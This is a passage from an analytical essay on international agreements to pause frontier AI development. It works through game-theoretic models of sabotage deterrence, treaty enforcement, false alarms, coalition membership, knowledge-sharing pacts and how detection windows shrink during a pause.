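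A second dispute concerns timing. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects progress to come in many small steps, with no obvious point at which to attack. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that the leader could add computing power gradually so that no single step provoked a response. David Abecassis of MIRI worries instead that an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that vague limits can also deter. For example, no rival has tested how large a cyberattack on American infrastructure would bring a nuclear response.

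But a vague limit is dangerous if each side also has a reason to strike early. Mazarr warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which governments watch each other obsessively and may start a war over a misreading. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. Nuclear deterrence leaves more room for error because a country that suffers a first strike can still retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which a nuclear first strike becomes less attractive as war becomes more destructive and as the chance of disarming the enemy falls. A country that loses the race to human-level AI cannot retaliate in a comparable way, so waiting does not protect it.

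Hendrycks and Khoja consider such comparisons unhelpful because MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance, not on retaliation. This addresses the objection that sabotage could not work without a second strike. It is a weaker reply to the objection that MAIM is unstable, because a state that can act only in advance has to decide on incomplete evidence.

The system would also require projects to stay vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers protected their projects well against covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. According to Delaney, an uncomfortable implication is that governments that favour MAIM might build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and forgo the highest level of cybersecurity. Weak security would also make it easier for criminals and other states to steal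 the models.

Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance, roughly, that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. He gives a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These figures are personal judgements, and he treats them as largely independent, although American resolve would also affect whether China attacked.

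Some critics would instead protect AI projects from attack. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they disperse and protect their infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise seek to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. This would reduce the temptation to strike first, but infrastructure that can survive a rival's attack can also survive an attack meant to enforce a treaty. Making every data centre safe from attack is therefore incompatible with keeping force as a last resort against violators.

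Verification would make sabotage less dangerous by giving states better evidence before they acted. Delaney thinks the stability of a MAIM regime depends crucially on verification, and Hendrycks and Khoja include it in the more stable versions of their plan. Sabotage therefore seems more useful as an agreement's final sanction than as a replacement for an agreement.

### Enforcement clauses in treaty drafts

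Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party that suspects a violation notifies the accused party, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the dispute continues, the executive council can investigate. If it finds a violation, it can impose more monitoring, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes.

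A party may take protective actions itself, without waiting for the council, if it has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is working towards superintelligence in violation of the rules. Except in an emergency, it should first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. It has to announce what it is targeting and when it will stop, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

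The available penalties are severe enough to deter violations at almost any detection probability, and they form a rough scale. The draft requires protective actions to be proportionate, but it doesn't say which penalty goes with which breach. A government that had exceeded a training limit could not tell how much worse the penalty would be if it continued, so the clause provides only weak marginal deterrence.

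Making threats credible is a bigger problem than making penalties large enough. A challenge inspection needs the council's consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. If a finding of violation also needed consensus, the council could punish smaller countries but neither of the two leading powers. Each would then have to act alone against the other, with sanctions that hurt both economies or with attacks on a nuclear-armed state. Those threats would be much harder to believe than the same threats against a small country with a few thousand chips.

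The draft also commits parties not to retaliate against measured protective actions. A government whose data centres had just been bombed would find this promise hard to keep and would have no incentive to keep it. The promise may be more useful for restraining third countries, which would have agreed in advance not to impose sanctions on the attacker.

A party that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, remove its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable under supervision. The draft relies on the state to comply with these terms even though it has already decided to leave. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

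The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues leaves states to enforce a pause, and this could work against a company that defied its government. But a government that sponsored a project that broke the pause would have to enforce it against itself, so the other parties would need a way to penalize that government themselves.

Scher and colleagues mention two stronger devices that their draft leaves out, one of them a kill switch in each large cluster that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips. The switch would work immediately and without the violator's consent, but a mistake would be irreversible, and either side might use it in a war unrelated to the agreement.

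The other threat is to withhold a licence that new chips need to keep working and that several parties must keep approving. If a party broke the agreement, the others could withhold approval without attacking anyone, then restore the licence once the dispute was over. A licence therefore seems the more credible threat, though a government could also withhold approval to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute. It would also take years to become effective, since chips already in use would not have the lock.

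## False alarms and the decision to join

A faulty sensor, a dishonest informant or a permitted training run that resembles a forbidden one can make a complying party look guilty. The false-alarm rate f is the chance that inspectors find a complying party in violation in a given period.

If nobody can tell a false alarm from a real one, the innocent party pays F and the agreement collapses, just as if it had cheated. Steady compliance is then worth

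[C − fF + δfR/(1 − δ)] / [1 − δ(1 − f)]

The numerator combines the payoff from complying, the expected penalty and the value of the race that may follow. The denominator reflects how long the agreement is likely to last.

In the running example, with δ = 0.8, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent lowers the value of steady compliance from 15 to 13.3 if there is no penalty, and to 10.8 if the penalty is 12. A party therefore has less to lose by cheating. It also risks punishment whatever it does, so only the extra risk from cheating, p − f, deters it. Compliance pays if

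(p − f) × L ≥ T − C

where L is everything a party loses when inspectors find against it, meaning the penalty plus the future benefits of the agreement. With no penalty, L is 6.7. Cheating then has to raise the risk of punishment by 30 percentage points, so p must be at least 35 per cent, compared with 25 per cent when inspectors never make mistakes. With a penalty of 12, L is 16.7 and the required p rises from 10 to 17 per cent.

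| False-alarm rate | Detection needed if F = 0 | Detection needed if F = 12 | Largest penalty at which joining still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 25% | 10% | No limit |
| **1%** | 27% | 11% | 200 |
| **5%** | 35% | 17% | 40 |
| **10%** | 45% | 24% | 20 |

The last column comes from the participation condition, which requires joining to be worth more than staying out. If A stays out, both sides race and A gets 1 per period. An honest member gets 3, minus an expected penalty of f × F. Joining is therefore better than staying out only while f × F is below 2. With 5 per cent false alarms, a penalty above 40 makes joining worse than racing.

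Even a penalty of 40 deters cheating only if the probability of detection, p, is at least 10 per cent. If p is lower, any penalty large enough to deter cheating also keeps honest states out. Without false alarms, a penalty of 32 is enough even when p is only 5 per cent.

A larger fine thus deters cheating but also discourages honest parties from joining, whereas more accurate detection deters cheating and makes membership safer. These figures probably understate the problem, since they count only false alarms about A. If inspectors were equally likely to accuse B wrongly, the agreement would collapse almost twice as often.

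### Punishing when nobody has cheated

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, explain why the parties cannot avoid this damage by ignoring alarms they believe to be false. Their model describes a cartel whose members restrict output to keep prices high. The firms cannot see each other's output, only the market price, which falls if someone overproduces but also if demand is weak.

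The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then restrict output again. A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but makes such a price war more likely. If the firms have chosen the trigger and the length of the price war well, this risk outweighs the gain, so no firm overproduces.

The firms then know that a low price must come from weak demand. They have to start the price war anyway, because if they let a low price pass, overproducing would carry no risk and they would all do it. Under noisy monitoring, some punishment must therefore occur even when nobody cheats.

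In a hypothetical industry that Green and Porter describe, the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling low enough to trigger a price war in any week of cooperation. Each war lasts ten weeks, so the firms fight about one a year. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s. In this model price wars hold the cartel together, though economists had usually taken them as a sign that a cartel was failing. By the same reasoning, an occasional suspension of an AI agreement would not show that the agreement had failed.

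Punishments of limited length can be better than permanent ones because less cooperation is lost after a false alarm. In the running example with 5 per cent false alarms and no penalty, a permanent punishment ends the agreement after 20 periods on average, even if A never cheats. If p is 50 per cent, five periods of racing are enough to deter cheating, and the parties can then return to the agreement. They comply about four-fifths of the time for as long as the relationship lasts, and steady compliance is worth 13.8 instead of 13.3. But the five-period punishment deters cheating only if p is at least 47 per cent, whereas 35 per cent is enough for the permanent one.

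The comparison with a cartel is seriously limited because an AI race leaves new models and knowledge behind. Firms can raise prices again after a price war, and Green and Porter assume an industry that stays the same over time. In an AI race, five periods might be long enough to build the system the agreement was supposed to prevent. Suspending some benefits of membership while leaving the limits on training in force would be safer.

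AI inspectors also have an advantage over the cartel, because evidence from a data centre usually points to a particular party. The cartel's members cannot tell which firm to punish, so they all suffer. Green and Porter mention that firms could make the price war longer when the price falls further, and an AI agreement could similarly match the length of a suspension to the strength of the evidence. They also cite Porter's result that a cartel earns more if it restricts output somewhat less than a monopolist would, since it then needs fewer or shorter price wars. This is another reason for an AI agreement to use a slightly looser standard when monitoring is poor.

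### From a query to a sanction

The better deterrence works, the larger the share of findings that are false. Suppose parties violate the agreement in one period out of 100, and inspectors have a 35 per cent chance of catching a violation and a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm when a party complies. In 10,000 periods, they would catch 35 violations and raise 495 false alarms. About 93 per cent of their findings would be mistaken, so a single alarm should lead to questions before punishment.

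A graded response could begin with a query, continue with an inspection if the answer is unsatisfactory, and end with a sanction only if the inspection confirms the suspicion. For example, sensors might flag 80 per cent of violations but also 20 per cent of innocent periods. If the parties punished on this evidence alone, they would deter cheating, but steady compliance would be worth only 10.6. If an inspection instead followed every flag, and confirmed 75 per cent of the real violations and wrongly confirmed 5 per cent of the false alarms, detection would fall from 80 to 60 per cent and false alarms from 20 to 1 per cent. Compliance would then be worth 14.6, and the agreement could support much larger penalties.

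The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already starts by giving the accused party five days to explain itself. Further steps would reduce mistakes but give a real violator more time, so the parties might allow a temporary freeze on the suspected activity while they investigate. A freeze of a few weeks would do an innocent party much less harm than a sanction.

The parties also have to decide how much evidence justifies a sanction. Suppose inspectors combine their evidence into a score that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for complying parties and 2 for violators. The table shows what happens as the parties raise the score needed to find a violation, assuming the only penalty is the collapse of the agreement.

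| Score needed | Violations missed | False alarms | Most misses that still deter | Value of steady compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 16% | 16% | 43% | 11.1 |
| **2** | 50% | 2.3% | 70% | 14.2 |
| **2.5** | 69% | 0.6% | 74% | 14.8 |
| **3** | 84% | 0.1% | 75% | Compliance fails |

Raising the required score from 1 to 2.5 protects honest parties and still deters cheating. At 3, inspectors miss too many violations to deter cheating unless the penalty rises to about 5. This combination of strict proof and a moderate penalty would be the best of the four if every government calculated as the model assumes. But if a government cheated anyway, inspectors would miss 84 per cent of violations. Since one missed breakout could do lasting harm, the parties may prefer a lower required score and accept more false alarms.

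Better evidence reduces both missed violations and false alarms, while moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other. If violators scored 3 on average instead of 2, a threshold of 2.5 would miss 31 per cent of violations instead of 69 per cent, without causing more false alarms.

The burden of proof matters most when the accused controls the evidence. If the accuser had to prove everything, a violator could protect itself by keeping inspectors out. Making the accused prove its innocence would let a rival harass it with accusations, and no state can prove that it has no hidden data centre. A reasonable compromise would put the burden on the accuser, but shift it once inspectors found a specific discrepancy, such as missing chips or a gap in the training records. The accused would then have to explain the discrepancy or open the site.

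Someone also has to settle disputed findings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains that in nuclear non-proliferation, the IAEA checks compliance and refers apparent breaches to states, which handle enforcement mainly through the UN Security Council. Inspectors can therefore report what they find without also choosing the punishment. The same paper describes chips that would block forbidden computations, combining verification and enforcement in one device. If such a chip wrongly classified lawful work as a violation, it would stop the work before anyone could object, so operators would need a quick way to have the chip unlocked.

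The council in the MIRI draft would be a poor judge of a dispute between the United States and China, since either country could block its decisions. The parties could instead appoint a panel of technical experts in advance, including some from other countries, to decide only whether the evidence met the agreed standard. If the panel overturned half of all wrongful findings, and no correct ones, before any penalty was due, the effective false-alarm rate would drop from 5 to 2.5 per cent and the largest penalty that honest parties could accept would double from 40 to 80.

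### Why agreements stay small or ask little

With more than two countries, a country that stays out may still benefit from the restraint of those that join. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett studied this problem for treaties that no outside authority can enforce. Barrett gives an example with ten identical countries in *The economics of international agreements for the protection of environmental and agricultural services* (1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

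Each country pays for its own cuts in pollution, but all ten benefit from them. Members choose the cuts that are best for the members as a group, and outsiders choose what is best for themselves. The agreement is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
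| **3** | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| **4** | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| **10** | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

Only three countries join, because a fourth would get 5,600 as a member but 6,200 as an outsider. The agreement therefore achieves only about 12 per cent of the possible gain. If all ten joined, a country that then left would increase its payoff from 20,000 to 32,600. The other nine would respond by cutting only a tenth less, because a larger reduction in their cuts would hurt them too.

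Repetition allows harsher punishments, but Barrett finds that it does not remove the problem if the parties can renegotiate. In the same FAO report, he simulates an agreement in which rich countries pay poor ones to protect biodiversity. Full cooperation could hold among as many as 71 rich countries when it added only 0.02 to their total benefits, but among no more than three when it added about 1,800.

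Agreements with many members therefore tend to be shallow. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* notes that most fisheries agreements require little of their signatories. It quotes Caldwell's judgement that, except for the fur seal convention, the conservation agreements negotiated before 1970 may have made little difference to the world's fisheries and wildlife. Downs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about arms control and trade.

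One advantage of an AI agreement here is that few countries can train the most capable models. An agreement between the United States and China would include most of the leading developers, and two parties can punish each other more effectively than 150 can. But an outsider may do more damage than in Barrett's example, where one polluter among ten only makes the others' efforts somewhat less useful. A single outsider that built an uncontrollable AI could defeat the purpose of a pause.

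Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up after a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every country to join, with a small group making the decisions, and they expect American and Chinese influence to bring in most of the reluctant countries.

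### Making membership better than staying out

The running example shows how free riding weakens both participation and compliance. Suppose the other countries would continue the agreement without A, and A would get 2 per period outside it instead of the 1 it gets from a race. With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the largest penalty at which A would join falls from 40 to 20. A also loses less from expulsion, so without a penalty the detection probability required for compliance rises from 35 to 65 per cent.

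Members could reserve some benefits for themselves, such as shared safety research or access to computing. If these were worth 0.5 per period, A would accept a penalty of up to 30, and the required detection probability would fall to 45 per cent. Making staying out worse by 0.5, for example by refusing to sell chips to non-members, would have the same effect on A's calculation. Either measure encourages both joining and complying, provided that a member loses the benefit when it breaks the rules.

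Scher and colleagues propose a coalition that would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It would restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to non-members and could add economic sanctions. These controls cost members sales and give outsiders a reason to develop their own supply, so it seems wise to offer the benefits before imposing them and to keep terms open for late entrants.

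Barrett observes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that trade restrictions can also turn joining into a coordination game, in which each country prefers to take part if enough others do. Suppose that, without trade restrictions, staying out is worth 2 more than joining, and that each member's refusal to trade lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.5. With three members, an outsider loses 1.5 and still does better staying out, but with five it loses 2.5 and would do better joining. The agreement could therefore remain tiny or grow to include everyone.

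A treaty can attract more members by taking effect only after enough countries have ratified it, so that none has to carry the burden almost alone. For an AI agreement, the threshold should probably depend on the members' share of chip production and computing power as well as on their number.

Barrett argues that direct payments alone hardly change what an agreement can achieve if it has to rely on threats that its members would really carry out. The Montreal Protocol's payments persuaded developing countries to take part, but the rich countries then had to ensure that each rich country paid its share. This moved the enforcement problem from cutting emissions to providing the money.

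### Trading knowledge for restraint

Sharing knowledge is another way to induce states to join. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary working paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a race between a leader and a laggard. In each period, either state can pay for research, which may produce a useful discovery or an accident that harms both. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage.

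Under the proposed pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares one of its older discoveries, so the gap between them stays constant. If the leader withholds knowledge or the laggard resumes research, both race from then on. The laggard receives useful technology without paying to develop it, and the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is experimenting.

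Whether the pact holds depends on the size of the gap and the value of ordinary AI advances:

- If ordinary advances are worth little, a large enough gap prevents a race. The laggard may accept the pact, or give up even without one because it has so little chance of winning.
- If they are worth a moderate amount, the gap may have to be neither too small nor too large. A laggard close behind would rather try to win, while a leader far ahead has too little to fear from a race to keep sharing.
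- If they are worth too much, no gap is suitable and the two states race.

In one numerical example from Stafford and Trager, the pact holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead. The laggard breaks it at a gap of one, and the leader breaks it at three or more. Surprisingly, high stakes help sustain the pact. When the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1 per period, the leader refuses to share at any gap because it no longer has enough reason to prevent a race. For the pact to hold at a gap of two, discoveries must also be frequent, and each must have a low chance of being transformative. The model measures the gap in discoveries, so the present American lead, which is measured in months, doesn't translate directly into it.

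Sharing knowledge with the laggard can work where paying it would fail. If the leader pays in money, its technological lead keeps growing until the laggard is no longer a threat, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and resumes research before it falls too far behind, so the deal fails from the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to punish a leader that breaks its word. In some other cases, however, only payments work.

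The pact can survive poor monitoring in one version of the model, where the laggard can do research in secret but an accident would expose it. The laggard may still prefer to comply if transformative AI is far away or if accidents are likely or costly. In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader must share something on a fixed schedule. A leader that has had bad luck may have nothing new to share, which the laggard cannot distinguish from cheating. The pact then collapses even though nobody broke it, much as weak demand starts a price war in Green and Porter's model of a cartel.

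Stafford and Trager compare the pact to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons objected to the first American and Soviet draft because they would have to give something up and would get nothing in return. The final 1968 treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. The historian Dane Swango disputes that this was a real bargain, because the United States had not committed to helping every state that renounced nuclear weapons and also shared technology with some that did not join the treaty. Some studies find that civilian assistance made recipients more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, though one of them also finds that states in the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme.

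Sharing AI knowledge carries a similar risk, because better training methods could help a laggard build the system it promised not to build. The pact also lets the leader keep working towards transformative AI, so it determines who builds the technology first but doesn't prevent it from being built. Stafford and Trager accept that a total ban on some research may be better for humanity when a technology is especially dangerous.

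Under a ban that applied to everyone, the leader could still share safety methods and permitted applications. It could also let other countries use its models without revealing how they work. That would be safer than sharing training methods, but it would act more like a reward for joining, because the recipient would learn little and the leader could withdraw access once it no longer feared a race. The access to infrastructure that Scher and colleagues would offer new members could also be withdrawn, unless some of the computers are in those countries or under joint control.

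## Detecting a violation in time to respond

An agreement with enough members and large enough penalties can still fail if inspectors discover a breakout only after it has succeeded. In the repeated game, the other party could always respond in the next period, but a breakout that wins a lasting lead may leave that party with no useful response. Detection then matters only within the response window, which runs from the start of a breakout until a response can no longer undo the advantage gained.

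Suppose the running example ends with the breakout. If the other party learns of it within the window, it restarts its own programme and both get 1. If it doesn't, the violator gets 5. Complying brings 3, so it is the better choice if the chance of timely detection is at least 50 per cent. The earlier threshold was 62.5 per cent because a violator kept its first period's gain even when caught. Evidence that arrives after the window closes does not count towards the 50 per cent, however conclusive it is.

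### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Gan makes the response window the centre of his model of a pause, a working paper of November 2026 that has not been peer reviewed. He wants to test proposals such as Plan A of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development. In Plan A, the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Gan's two countries are a leader and a follower that is six months behind, and they play one round:

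1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race.
2. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance. Each then decides whether to pause or to continue in secret.
3. If only one continues, inspectors discover it at a random time, at an average rate of m findings per month. If they do so within the window of w months, the other country can restart, and both end up in a race. Otherwise the breakout succeeds.

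The payoffs combine survival, control and cost. Survival is worth 1 to each country and sole strategic control another 4, which the countries share equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. This gives

- C = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
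- R = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

The chance that inspectors find nothing within the window is e^(−mw). A violator gets T in that case and R otherwise, so compliance pays if

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w

The logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a window of 12 months, m must be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. This rate gives the 32 per cent chance of timely detection mentioned earlier. The running example, where cheating is more tempting, would need nearly twice that rate.

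Both countries must also consent to the cost. In Gan's example each pays 27 × m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing:

m ≤ (C − R) / cost per unit of monitoring

The most monitoring the countries will pay for is therefore 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings per month. Any level between 0.032 and 0.056 can support the agreement, and both countries prefer the lowest because it costs the least. As the window shortens, the lower limit rises until it meets the upper one at 6.9 months, which Gan calls the critical window. Below that, the monitoring needed for deterrence costs more than cooperation is worth.

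### Deterring a breakout and preventing one

Monitoring can deter a breakout by making it not worth the risk, yet still be too weak to prevent one. This matters if a government might miscalculate, since monitoring that only just deters would still let 68 per cent of attempts succeed. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a government attempts a breakout against its own interests, the overall chance of a successful breakout is 3.4 per cent with monitoring that only just deters, and 0.5 per cent with monitoring that stops nine attempts in ten. The countries in Gan's example would not pay for the stronger monitoring, because it costs more than three times what they gain by cooperating.

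Larger penalties do not close this gap, because they can replace detection only against governments that respond to them. If the other country could impose an extra loss of 1.5 on a violator caught in time, a 19 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter. But if the parties cut their monitoring to that level, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 81 per cent of the time.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

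In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, even though it is only six months behind. At first, about 81 per cent of its progress comes from diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to learn from the leader and has to rely on its own, slower research.

Neither country's AI improves during the pause, but both keep building data centres. Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months and that this doubles the speed of research every year. A secret programme that starts later in the pause has more computing power, so it takes less time to reach the leader's level.

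| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| **6** | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| **12** | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| **18** | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| **24** | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the window for detecting a violation in time to respond falls below 6.9 months. By month 24, both countries would rather race, for a payoff of 1, than pay for enough monitoring. The capability gap is still the same as on the first day, so a government that tracked only the gap would miss the change.

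An inspection schedule that works at the start can therefore fail later. Suppose inspectors check every three months, and each check has a 10 per cent chance of finding a secret programme. Four checks fit into the first window, so the chance of timely detection is 34 per cent, just enough to deter. By month 24, only one or two checks fit, and the chance falls to between 10 and 19 per cent.

Gan varies the assumptions to see how long cooperation can last:

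| Change to the example | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|
| **None** | Month 18.9 |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | Month 31.8 |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | Never possible |
| **Restarting takes one month** | Month 14.8 |
| **Restarting takes two months** | Month 10.9 |
| **Computing power doubles every three months** | Month 10.9 |
| **Both do the same verified safety research** | Month 25.5 |

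After month 31.8, the example's 36-month pause will end before a secret programme could catch up. That month is therefore a limit of the game, not a date when cooperation fails.

Each month of delay in responding means about four fewer months of cooperation. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives an accused party five days to explain itself, which would use up little of a 12-month window, but a long dispute over the evidence could use up most of it. Parties could save time by agreeing in advance on what they may do while an investigation continues, and by keeping their paused programmes ready to restart.

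Joint safety research makes cooperation more valuable. In Gan's simulation, the follower normally learns about safety at half the leader's speed. If the treaty obliges it to match the leader, the chance of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause falls by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Applying the same relative cut to the 10 per cent risk in the game raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting, and both countries are willing to pay for more monitoring. The treaty would have to verify this research too, but the extension survives as long as that adds less than 27 per cent to the cost of monitoring.

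The parties could also keep the window open longer by limiting new chips, since in the model it shrinks only because computing power grows. Better protection of the leader's methods would lengthen it from the start. If diffusion were half as fast, the follower would need 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12. Sharing training methods with the follower, as in Stafford and Trager's pact, would probably shorten the window, which is another reason to share safety methods and applications instead.

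### Rivals that are nearly equal

A follower still six months behind, but with as much computing power as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and neither country would pay for that. If monitoring cost half as much, they could at least begin a pause.

When the countries are also equal in capability, whichever one cheats takes the lead immediately. If any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Cooperation can last until month 12.4 if a breakout must gain the equivalent of 12 months of normal development to be decisive, but it cannot begin if six months' worth is enough.

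Unequal prospects also make cooperation harder. Suppose the leader would win 55 per cent of the control in an open race, instead of half, and keeps that share under the agreement. The follower now gets less from cooperating, so it is more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay for monitoring. Cooperation then lasts only until month 10.8.

These results are discouraging for an agreement between the United States and China. If the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the window would already be shorter than Gan's critical window on the first day of the pause. A pause could then start only if monitoring cost less than in his example.

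### Whether restarting the race is a believable reply

Deterrence in this model depends on the threat to restart. The threat is credible if, after a timely finding, the innocent country prefers racing (payoff R) to waiting while the violator advances (payoff S). In Gan's terms, this holds when the share of control it recovers, multiplied by the chance of surviving a race, exceeds the extra cost of development plus the extra risk to survival. In the example, the country recovers 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. It loses 0.6 in development costs and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 from the higher risk, or 0.8 in total, so it restarts.

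This calculation uses a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, but in the scenario that Gan simulates, a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. At that risk, the leader would do better to let the follower go ahead than to race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring can deter it. A race becomes safe enough for the leader's threat to be believable only after 6.1 months of safety research. By month 10.4, the window has shrunk so much that deterrence is too expensive.

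With a less dangerous technology, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain less from a pause. If a race carries a 28 per cent risk, cooperation ends almost immediately at the original monitoring cost and lasts until month 5.3 at half that cost. The agreement therefore seems most fragile when the danger is either very high or fairly low.

If responding to a violation by racing would be nearly suicidal, the parties need another response that takes effect in time. Keeping the violator's deposit or cutting off its access to shared computing would take effect quickly without making anyone's AI more dangerous, but neither would stop a project that already had all the chips it needed. Sabotage might stop such a project, but it would risk war.

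### How far to rely on the dates

Gan describes his dates as conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The values he assigns to survival and control are not based on evidence, and the monitoring cost is also hypothetical. He used Anthropic's model Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulations, and says he checked all of its output.

Gan's most questionable assumption is that a breakout succeeds as soon as the follower passes the leader's frozen level. In his simulation, a leader that noticed nothing and restarted on schedule would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The game therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to disable its rival. Gan also fixes the leader's own window for a breakout at 12 months. If that window shrank as computing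 power grew, cooperation would end at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

In the game, findings are always true and public, so false alarms never harm an innocent party. The cost of monitoring includes resources but not the secrets that inspections may expose. Both omissions make cooperation look easier than it would be. Limiting the game to one round makes cooperation look harder, because the hope of renewing the agreement would give countries another reason to comply. The speed of AI development has little effect on the last date for cooperation. When Gan doubles the time that AI takes to go from automating programming to surpassing human scientists, from 18 to 36 months, that date moves only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

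The direction of the main result is more reliable than the dates. Inspectors will have less time to find secret programmes as the pause goes on if those programmes can use a growing stock of chips.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Gan treats a breakout as a single decision. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two competing firms change their speed of development at any moment. They suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g, which is less than the maximum development speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

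A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and fall at a rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Firms that race develop at full speed, while firms that pace stay level with the safety threshold. If both race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If one firm slows down while its rival races, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh compare these amounts with the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes while the firms race:

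- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- If it is between the two amounts, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Between these limits, both firms would do better by pacing, so they face something like a trust dilemma. Below 0.5, both firms earn more by racing, so they have no reason of their own to agree on restraint, even if a disaster would also harm everyone else. Faster safety progress lowers both limits, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

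These results assume that each firm always sees the other's progress. In practice, companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag, during which a new capability stays hidden and brings neither profit nor danger. A firm can then race unseen until the lag has passed, and by the time its rival responds, the firm has a permanent lead.

How much the detection lag matters depends on the hazard. If the hazard is low, firms do not pace, however short the lag. If it is high, they can pace even with a very long lag, because racing is a bad choice even for a firm that nobody is watching. In between, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. For a constant hazard of 0.7 and a discount rate of 3, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.2 units of time. At a hazard of 0.9, the maximum is about 0.6. The units are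 arbitrary, but the maximum lag is about three times as long at the higher hazard.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within companies could shorten the lag. An AI agreement that required testing only for released models would not shorten the lag, so inspectors would need to know about models that companies have trained but not announced.

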